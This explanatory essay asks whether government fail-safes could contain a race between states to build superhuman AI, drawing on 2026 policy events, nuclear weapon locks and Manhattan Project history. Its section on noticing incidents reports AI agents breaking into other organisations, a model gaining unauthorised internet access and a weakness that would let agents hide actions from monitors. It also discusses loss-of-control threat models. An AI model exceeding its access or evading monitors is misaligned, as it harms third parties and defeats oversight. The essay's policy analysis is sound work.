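# Could government fail-safes contain a race between states to build superhuman AI?

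## The question and the terms it needs

Superhuman AI is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Scholars of international relations worry about what would happen if rival states, above all the United States and China, each tried to build it first. One reassuring answer is that governments would make sure they could stop a dangerous system before it escaped. They have police, courts and control over the electricity supply, and none of them wants a catastrophe on its own territory.

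The argument over that answer has three steps. The first is the claim that governments would build safeguards because they have the motive and the means. Critics reply that a government's own scientists, generals and leaders may want the dangerous capability, for the dominance it promises or because they fear a rival will have it, and that people who want a system built are a poor choice to control its off switch. The third step is the objection that even if these people acted in good faith, a system smarter than its overseers might find a way around any safeguard they had devised.

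The sceptic has to argue both that governments would not reliably halt projects early and that safeguards would not contain a superhuman system. If governments did reliably halt them, no safeguard would have to contain such a system. If the safeguards worked, humanity would keep control of the system, although a state's ambition to build it would still alarm its neighbours.

### AGI and superintelligence

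Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Definitions differ slightly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to match the most competent humans. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the American policy research organisation RAND, each chose their own definition, but they mostly mean a system that works at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, with some autonomy.

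Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be about as far beyond us as we are beyond frogs.

AGI and superintelligence could arrive close together. AI systems already help engineers build AI systems. If each generation is better at that work than the last, progress could keep accelerating, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that procurement and production would still take time, however brilliant the ideas. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and many forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. Governments would have years to notice trouble and respond if the passage from AGI to superintelligence were slow, but perhaps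 only weeks if it were fast.

One of these words has recently become easy to misread in American government documents. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal statute, which is broad enough to include software that recommends films. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, Trump said the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the replacement was already a term of art.

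*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) describes the new force, which Trump gave the task of keeping America ahead in super intelligence. By "super intelligence" he meant AI in general. Someone who knew only the term's older sense, a machine beyond human ability, would think he was announcing a national effort to build one.

Less than a week before the order, members of Congress had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses "superintelligence" in roughly its older sense. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill targets AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. The second half of that definition would cover a system with modest general ability if it were dangerous enough.

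The official definition may change again. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new federal definition, that the proposal might stay private, and that only Congress can change the statute. At the end of November, Trump announced that the US stock market regulator would soon make the new term mandatory, but *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither the White House nor the regulator had details ready.

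### Fail-safes and the disasters they address

A safeguard is any rule, institution, device or agreement meant to keep an AI project or system from causing catastrophe. A fail-safe is a safeguard that halts or limits a project or system once something goes wrong. An inspection before a company trains a new model is a safeguard but not a fail-safe, while an order to cut the power to its data centre is both. The order works only if someone notices the fault, someone with authority acts on it, and the action takes effect in time.

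Engineers use the term "fail-safe" more strictly. A train's air brakes clamp shut when pressure drops, so a broken hose stops the train without anyone having to decide to stop it. Most measures governments could take on AI lack this property, because the project continues if officials hesitate, disagree or fail to notice a problem.

One disaster leaders fear is that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. International relations theorists call the present world an anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues argue that a decisive advantage could turn that anarchy into a hierarchy with one state at the top.

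Experts disagree about whether AI could deliver such a lead. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off the network. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that this may not matter much, because leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. If they expect a rival to gain the power to disarm them, they may attack first even if they are wrong. For the same reason, states could race to build AGI even if it would not give them such a lead.

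The other disaster is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. This does not require malice. Rendall and colleagues describe the main worry as one of side effects. A system pursuing some goal might use up resources that people need, much as people building a dam flood an anthill without any grudge against ants. Loss of control does not require consciousness either, since a system can carry out a strategy whether or not it experiences anything.

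Leaders have reason to hurry if they fear a rival's decisive advantage, but reason to slow down if they fear losing control. A fail-safe that addresses one of these dangers may make the other worse.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building interceptor missiles around Moscow to protect the city from nuclear attack. American planners relied on the threat of retaliation, which worked only if their warheads could get through, so they responded in part by putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union followed with multiple-warhead missiles of its own. Both populations ended up facing more warheads than before, though each government could describe its choices as defensive.

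The dilemma may be harder to manage with AI because nobody can count capability the way satellites count missile silos. Rendall and colleagues stress that even expert assessments of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same technology and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, and each may then assume the worst.

A race is a competition in which each state trades safety for speed because its leaders fear that the other will build superhuman AI first. Whether the United States and China are racing in this sense is contested. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments guess at each other's progress, and that faster and more open development might calm them. Miles Brundage sees the pace itself as the danger, because competitors under pressure cut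 corners on safety and security. Their disagreement is largely about whether rivals in a hurry would be open with each other. The Soviet and American record gives little reason to expect this, at least without an agreement that requires it.

### Who builds the systems, and how fast they improve

Companies rather than government ministries build the leading AI systems. On the day of the renaming order, Trump also signed a voluntary accord on the control and audit of advanced models. Arnold & Porter lists his co-signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip designer Nvidia. MeriTalk reported that the administration opened a single website for federal services the same day and ran it on models from Google and xAI.

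States do have programmes of their own. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that places America in a "race for global technology dominance" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, the programme draws on the national laboratories' supercomputers. Its stated purpose, however, is to speed up science in fields such as materials and semiconductors.

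The public also gets most of its information about the technology and its risks from the companies that sell it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes in the same article that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge how fast the work is going. Officials deciding when to halt a project will often depend on its owner for the evidence.

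The pace of progress determines how long that official has. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra, who works at METR, put one Anthropic model's time horizon at about five hours and that of its successor, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra did not take the second number literally because its statistical margin ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

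On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would increase about tenfold in a year.

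METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central estimate that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. It warned that the true speed-up in capabilities might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, partly because the scores come from tasks that are easy to check. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October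 2026* (2026) states at the top.

Other evidence from the same month is less dramatic. METR's staff judged none of the results useful when they asked models to design new tests for AI systems, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's internal data that the length of the real research tasks its models could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend in the famous charts.

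Both readings may be right, if models advance quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer and slowly on tasks that require judgment. The designer of a fail-safe would still have reason to worry, because a computer can check whether an attempt to break into a system has succeeded.

Legislation moves more slowly than AI advances. The two bills to ban superintelligence reached Congress in late September and were still in committee in November. At the rate Faisal reports, the time horizon grows by nearly half in two months.

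### Four things a fail-safe might have to stop

The phrase "government fail-safe" covers four quite different jobs.

1. Stopping a company. A government has jurisdiction here. It can use licences, inspectors, courts and, in the last resort, the power supply. It needs to know what the company is doing and to be willing to bear the cost of a halt.
2. Stopping the state's own programme. The people with the authority to halt it may be the people who ordered it, and secrecy can keep everyone else out. What remains is restraint from within: a legislature that controls the budget, a court, a leader who changes course, scientists who refuse.
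3. Stopping a rival's programme. No court order reaches across the border. A government can bargain for limits that both sides can check, or it can threaten sabotage or attack.
4. Stopping the AI system itself. A statute does not bind a machine. The means are technical, such as monitoring, restricted access to networks and a way to cut the power, and they have to work even if the system can anticipate them.

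Success at one job does not ensure success at another. The accord that Trump signed with the six companies covers their internal controls, auditors and boards. Full compliance might restrain a company and help its engineers catch a misbehaving model, but it would do nothing about a secret military laboratory or a project in another country. The jobs can also conflict. If a government halts its own companies, a rival may take the lead. Threatening a rival's data centres may prompt the rival to hide them, which would make any later agreement harder to check.

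The timing also differs. Companies, ministries and foreign governments are made up of people who respond to law, money and fear, and a government can approach them long before a dangerous system exists. Once one exists, only technical means of controlling it are left. Rendall and colleagues hold that a superintelligence determined to resist would defeat those means, and that it could be stopped only before it became superintelligent. If they are right, a fail-safe has to act on the builders while the system is still weaker than its overseers.

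## Why governments might build safeguards, and what they could halt at home

To stop a project while its system is still weak, a government would have to act before the system has done much harm, and probably over the objections of the people building it. Optimists think governments would do this because an AI system that nobody can correct or shut down threatens their leaders' survival and hold on power. They argue that states have the police power, money and expertise to prevent such a system, and that states have safeguarded dangerous technology before, including nuclear warheads.

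### What the argument asks of leaders

The argument holds even if leaders have very little virtue, which makes it stronger than it may look. A dictator who cares nothing for his subjects still has reason to fear a machine that could remove him from power, perhaps more reason than a president who will leave office in two years anyway. Leaders can shift the consequences of many of their mistakes onto other people, but if a superintelligence escaped human control, they would lose their power along with everyone else.

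However, wanting to survive does not determine how much risk a leader will take. Leaders start wars that may end in their own overthrow, usually because they think the alternative is worse. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence and chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, presumably wants to survive as much as anyone does, but he sees a greater danger in foreign adversaries getting ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. A few days earlier, he had rejected the idea of pausing work on more advanced models, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported.

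Leaders also have to believe in the danger before they can see it. Some American officials seem to take it seriously. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), which summarises an executive order of 2 June, warns of systems that can find unknown flaws in software and carry out complex operations with very little human help. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report in October from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". But commissioning a report does not show that officials are worried enough to halt a valuable project.

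It is easier to show that governments have the means to halt AI at home, at least when companies run it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and disabled both for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government did not need to send police or cut the power. It also did not need much money, because the company and its customers bear most of the cost of an order to stop.

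Governments are weaker on expertise, because the best engineers in the field mostly work for the companies. The June order, for example, began with a finding by researchers at Amazon. A government can buy or borrow expertise, but if it borrows from one company to judge another, it has to take both companies' interests into account.

If leaders do have the motive and the means, they would want safeguards. But they might still not have them ready before the danger arrives, and the optimist's main evidence on that point is historical.

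### Locks on nuclear weapons

By the start of the 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and some officials in Washington were no longer sure who could fire them. According to declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute, President Kennedy wondered whether the control of weapons assigned to allies conformed to American law. Officials wanted locks that would prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

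On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons already with NATO commands and all those it would send later, whether in American or allied hands. The following March, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

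A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. The earliest PALs were little more than locks in the control and firing systems, according to doc.surf's *Permissive action link*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. They kept unauthorized people from setting off the weapon or removing its safety features. Later designs encrypt information the weapon needs to detonate properly, so a thief who got past the lock would gain little. Some also wreck the weapon, without a nuclear explosion, if someone defeats the other protections.

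The armed forces did not welcome the idea. Commanders want a weapon to go off only when ordered, but they also want it to work every time they give the order. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use but makes the weapon somewhat less reliable when it is needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. The engineers renamed the device because officers disliked an earlier name that sounded too much like a prohibition.

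Kennedy's order applied to weapons in Europe. The government was slower to decide on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. In August 1963, officials postponed the decision until they had a feasibility study, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

A famous story about the Minuteman missile suggests that operators may defeat a safeguard they do not want. Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the missiles eventually got their locks, but that Strategic Air Command then set the codes to eight zeros. By his account, commanders feared that a real code might delay a launch in wartime, and the crews' checklist told them to check that nobody had dialled in any other number. The air force denied this in a written answer to Congress in 2014, stating that nobody had ever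 used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair relied heavily on his memory of the job, the air force had an obvious interest in denying his account, and the dispute remains open.

If Blair was right, a president could have believed for years in a Minuteman safeguard that his own officers had made useless. But the handling of US nuclear weapons in Europe still supports the claim that states will restrain their own forces. The government saw a danger there, overruled its generals, paid for a technical fix and put it into service.

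Kennedy's locks on nuclear weapons are weaker support for a fail-safe on AI. He ordered them when the weapons were already abroad, and he could act late because a warhead in a bunker doesn't get more dangerous while officials argue, but an AI project might. The locks also let the United States keep its whole arsenal. Once there were plans for the locks, it could start sending weapons to Europe again, so the safeguard made it easier to spread them. Halting an AI project means giving up the capability, at least for a time.

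The locks restrained thieves, allies and disobedient officers, but they left the president's own power to use the weapons intact and, if anything, increased it. A leader who wants to stay in charge has an excellent reason to install such locks. The same reason might lead him to strictly control who may use a superhuman AI, without making him want to stop building it.

### Noticing that something is wrong

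A halt at home needs people who notice, decide and act, and in 2026 the trouble started with noticing.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after that disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

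OpenAI then reviewed its models' earlier activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had breached three organisations in incidents going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

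These delays were typical. Companies disclosed such incidents "often weeks or months after they occurred", according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Some incidents may also have gone unreported. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

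Legislators have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the ordinary limit at 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. China requires network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

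The reporting deadlines in these laws generally run from when the developer discovers an incident. OpenAI learned the truth about the Hugging Face attack nine days after it began. If the attack had met both states' definitions and New York's law had already been in force, a report would have been due in New York by 23 July and in California by 4 August. A stricter deadline would have shortened the time between discovery and report, but not the nine days before discovery.

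The attack might not have met the definitions anyway. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but a break-in at another company could fall outside both. Requiring death or injury is a sensible way to spare officials from trivial reports, but it is nearly backwards for a fail-safe, because the most useful warnings come before anyone is harmed.

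Washington has no such law for AI developers in general and is building a reporting system by agreement. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force resolved to work out how laboratories should give the government "early warnings" of breaches and similar problems, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The four officials who lead the force publicly warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

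They gave the job of building the system to one of their number, Emil Michael, an under-secretary at the Defense Department. On 12 November he described progress on national standards for reporting, and CNA gave no date for their completion. The same meeting discussed how banks, energy suppliers and other critical businesses might report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects firms when they share information about digital threats was due to expire the next month. (The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September is for warnings between governments.)

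The government's fastest warning of the year came from Amazon researchers. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and within three days officials had heard of the researchers' finding and acted on it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". Outsiders could test Fable 5 because it was on sale, so nobody at Amazon could have warned officials about a model that Anthropic was still training privately.

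### Deciding to stop

The June case also shows how hard it is to decide what to do after a warning. The Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of a model unusually skilled at breaking into software. The administration considered this serious enough to restrict the model, and accused Anthropic of recklessness. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full abilities of the restricted version, Mythos 5.

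Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that the method had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos and that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. It also complained that the government's letter had given no details of the concern. An outsider cannot easily tell who was right, because the company had a strong incentive to play down the danger and the officials had acted in three days on someone else's research.

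A government that waits for proof may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion, it will sometimes be wrong. After a few public mistakes, officials may grow reluctant to act again. Engineers call this the problem of false alarms. No law can remove it, but a government can reduce it by testing models itself before their release. Anthropic promised to make that easier after June by giving official testers earlier access to its most advanced models and providing staff to work alongside them.

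Officials used export controls, which are designed to restrict what foreigners may obtain. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

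The law firm advises companies to consider whether they need such checks. If companies build them, the next order of this kind will stop much less, because Americans could keep using the model and American engineers could keep training its successor. An official would need some other authority to halt a training run inside the United States.

The European Commission has a more suitable power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power applies to the European market, so an American company could withdraw its model from Europe and keep training the next one in Texas.

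China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, but not research that an institute or company keeps to itself, which is where a dangerous system would probably first appear. The two American state laws require developers to keep officials informed, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeated one in New York. Neither law gives officials the power to shut a project down.

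Since October, Washington has become more organised on AI but has added few new powers. The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to do its work, until about 12 February 2027, though it can take longer if needed. At the rate of progress METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can finish would more than double in those 120 days. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave managing risk mainly to the industry, Hindustan Times reported. The charter directs the force to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

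The Justice Department has created its own task force, which it announced on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purpose as coordinating the department's cases and protecting American technology against misuse by foreign states, criminals and dishonest companies. Prosecutors can charge people who misuse AI systems, but it is less clear whom they would charge if a system got out of control while everyone involved was obeying the law.

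That leaves the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement between Trump and the six companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January as well.

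An auditor could help a company notice a fault sooner, especially if the auditor has access to the company's own monitoring. But the dates agreed in December are for teams, standards and meetings. None of them requires a company to stop a project that its auditor thinks is unsafe.

The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Who might order a halt | On what trigger | What the halt would cover | Does the order bind? |
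|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | A national security concern about foreign access | Use of a model by foreign nationals, at home or abroad | Yes |
| European Commission | A breach of the AI Act or a serious systemic risk | Availability of a model in the EU | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Chinese regulators | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | AI services offered to the public in China | Yes |
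| California and New York | None: their laws require reports (New York's from January 2027) | Nothing | The duty to report binds, but there is no power to halt |
| Super Intelligence Force | None: it reviews risks and makes recommendations | Nothing | No |
| Boards of the companies in the White House Accord | Their own judgment, informed by auditors | The company's own projects | Within the company only: the Accord has no legal force |

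### Who pressed stop in 2026

The June order worked quickly but did not last long. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers had Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that 18 days had passed since the models disappeared. The government did gain stronger safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic made in consultation with officials during that time.

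The order applied to the use of the models and did not affect Anthropic's other products. That summer the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, to partners it had vetted (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In both cases officials decided who could have a finished model. The decisions to halt training were the companies' own.

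OpenAI announced the first of these on 18 August, a month after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources towards safety. The pause was narrower than that headline suggests, lasting two weeks and covering the training that prepares the newest models for release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The company also held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on 28 August.

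Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it suspended both training and internal use of its most advanced models. During the pause, the company searched its defences for weaknesses and repaired those it found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

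Two companies in fierce competition stopped valuable work without being ordered to, and OpenAI acted much faster in September than it had in July. Competition therefore does not make every pause impossible, which is some reason for optimism. A short pause may even benefit a company that expects to lose customers or face new laws if its models keep breaking into other people's computers.

But the pauses were all short, and the companies chose what to stop, what counted as a repair and when to restart. No outside body had to approve the restart. An 11-day pause to fix a known fault is also weak evidence of how a company would behave if the fault had no known remedy and the halt might last for years. Such a halt would cost far more, and the company would be far more tempted to decide that the problem was not so bad.

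A government would then have to impose the halt, perhaps on a company that refused to comply. Nobody tested this in 2026, because Anthropic obeyed at once. American history suggests the legal basis would matter a great deal. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it without Congress. Export controls rest on a statute. A president who ordered a company to stop training at home without a statute behind him might win in court, but he could not count on it.

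A state's own programme is even harder to regulate. The California and New York laws apply to companies. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and China's rules exclude research that never reaches the public. If a defence ministry were building the dangerous system, none of the bodies in the table would have clear authority to stop it, so someone inside the state would have to halt it.

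## Why a state's scientists might press on

Sceptics of government fail-safes expect the people inside a state's AI project to press on even if none of them has bad intentions.

Suppose the head of such a project learns of a fault that would take six months to fix. If she thinks a rival state is six months behind, fixing it would use up her whole lead. If she also thinks the first state to build superhuman AI will gain a decisive advantage, losing the lead may mean living under the rival's orders permanently. A fault that is probably harmless can then look like the smaller risk. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think officials in this position might accept even a double-digit chance of losing control of the system.

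Secrecy makes it harder for anyone to correct a scientist who is mistaken. Legislators and journalists cannot object to a project they have never heard of, and most of the staff see only their own part. Intelligence about the rival reaches a handful of people, some of whom may have staked their careers on the threat being real. The scientists also get money, equipment and standing from the project and would lose all of it if the project closed.

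On this view, the state responsible for the fail-safe also wants the capability. Two secret weapons programmes of the last century fit this argument well, because their scientists kept racing a rival who had already given up on the weapon.

### The physicists and the ignition question

Physicists took the idea of an atomic bomb to the American government, which was slow to act on it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how a letter from Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard won President Roosevelt's support in 1939, but the work then made little progress under a committee with little money. When British scientists sent their latest findings, the committee's head filed the report without showing it to his researchers. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to America to find out why nobody had replied. He and the American physicist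 Ernest Lawrence then pressed the case in Washington. The government spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three.

The physicists had good reason to hurry. A chemist in Berlin had discovered fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, and Ord notes that German officials met in secret to discuss it in April 1939 and started a project immediately afterwards.

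Even in that hurry, they considered whether their bomb might destroy the world. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. The fusion would release more heat and set off more fusion, and the fire might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago and was on holiday in Michigan. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton drove Oppenheimer to a lake to talk in private.

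Compton later recalled believing that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have abandoned the project if the odds of catastrophe had been worse than about three in a million. Other physicists doubted that anyone had ever calculated such odds. But if Compton's memory was roughly right, a senior manager of the Manhattan Project was willing to stop it if the risk was too high, even if that meant Hitler got the bomb.

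The condition was never triggered. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, judged a runaway fire very unlikely. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument at length in a secret report, LA-602, but only in 1946, the year after the first test (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

The calculation compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei add energy to hot air with the rate at which electrons lose it by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where the physics was uncertain, the three men chose the value that made ignition more likely. In one version they treated every collision between nitrogen nuclei as if it led to fusion. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains shrank as the air got hotter, but it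 reached its low of about 1.6 only at around a hundred billion degrees, and a real bomb heats the air to a few million. They still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

When the first bomb went off in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured it in the early 1950s and found that the nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the measurement.

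Historians and philosophers still argue over whether the test was reckless. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the physicists, arguing that some of the best minds of their generation did the calculation and checked one another's work. Bethe told an interviewer that he had been completely certain and had not even thought about the question during the test. Ord and other critics reply that people can miss mistakes in their own calculations. This happened in 1954, when American weapon designers overlooked a reaction in one of the materials of a hydrogen bomb. The explosion, known as Castle Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

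The ignition episode supports the optimist more than critics usually allow, since the scientists raised the danger themselves and took it seriously. But that danger was unusually easy to assess, because they could put an upper limit on it using known physics and a pessimistic guess. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether a superhuman AI system would escape control, so a scientist who would stop only if shown that the risk was too high might never stop.

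### The missing German bomb

In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and seized the papers of a leading German physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany did not have an atomic bomb and was not close to having one. Officials in Washington wanted more proof, and work at Los Alamos did not slow down while they kept looking. The search continued until the following spring, when Allied troops captured the German physicists and their unfinished reactor.

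Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project from Britain, did leave. He had agreed to work on the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that he was shocked in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in 1944, he heard that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and he asked to go home. The security services suspected him of being a spy and let him leave on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit Los Alamos for reasons of conscience.

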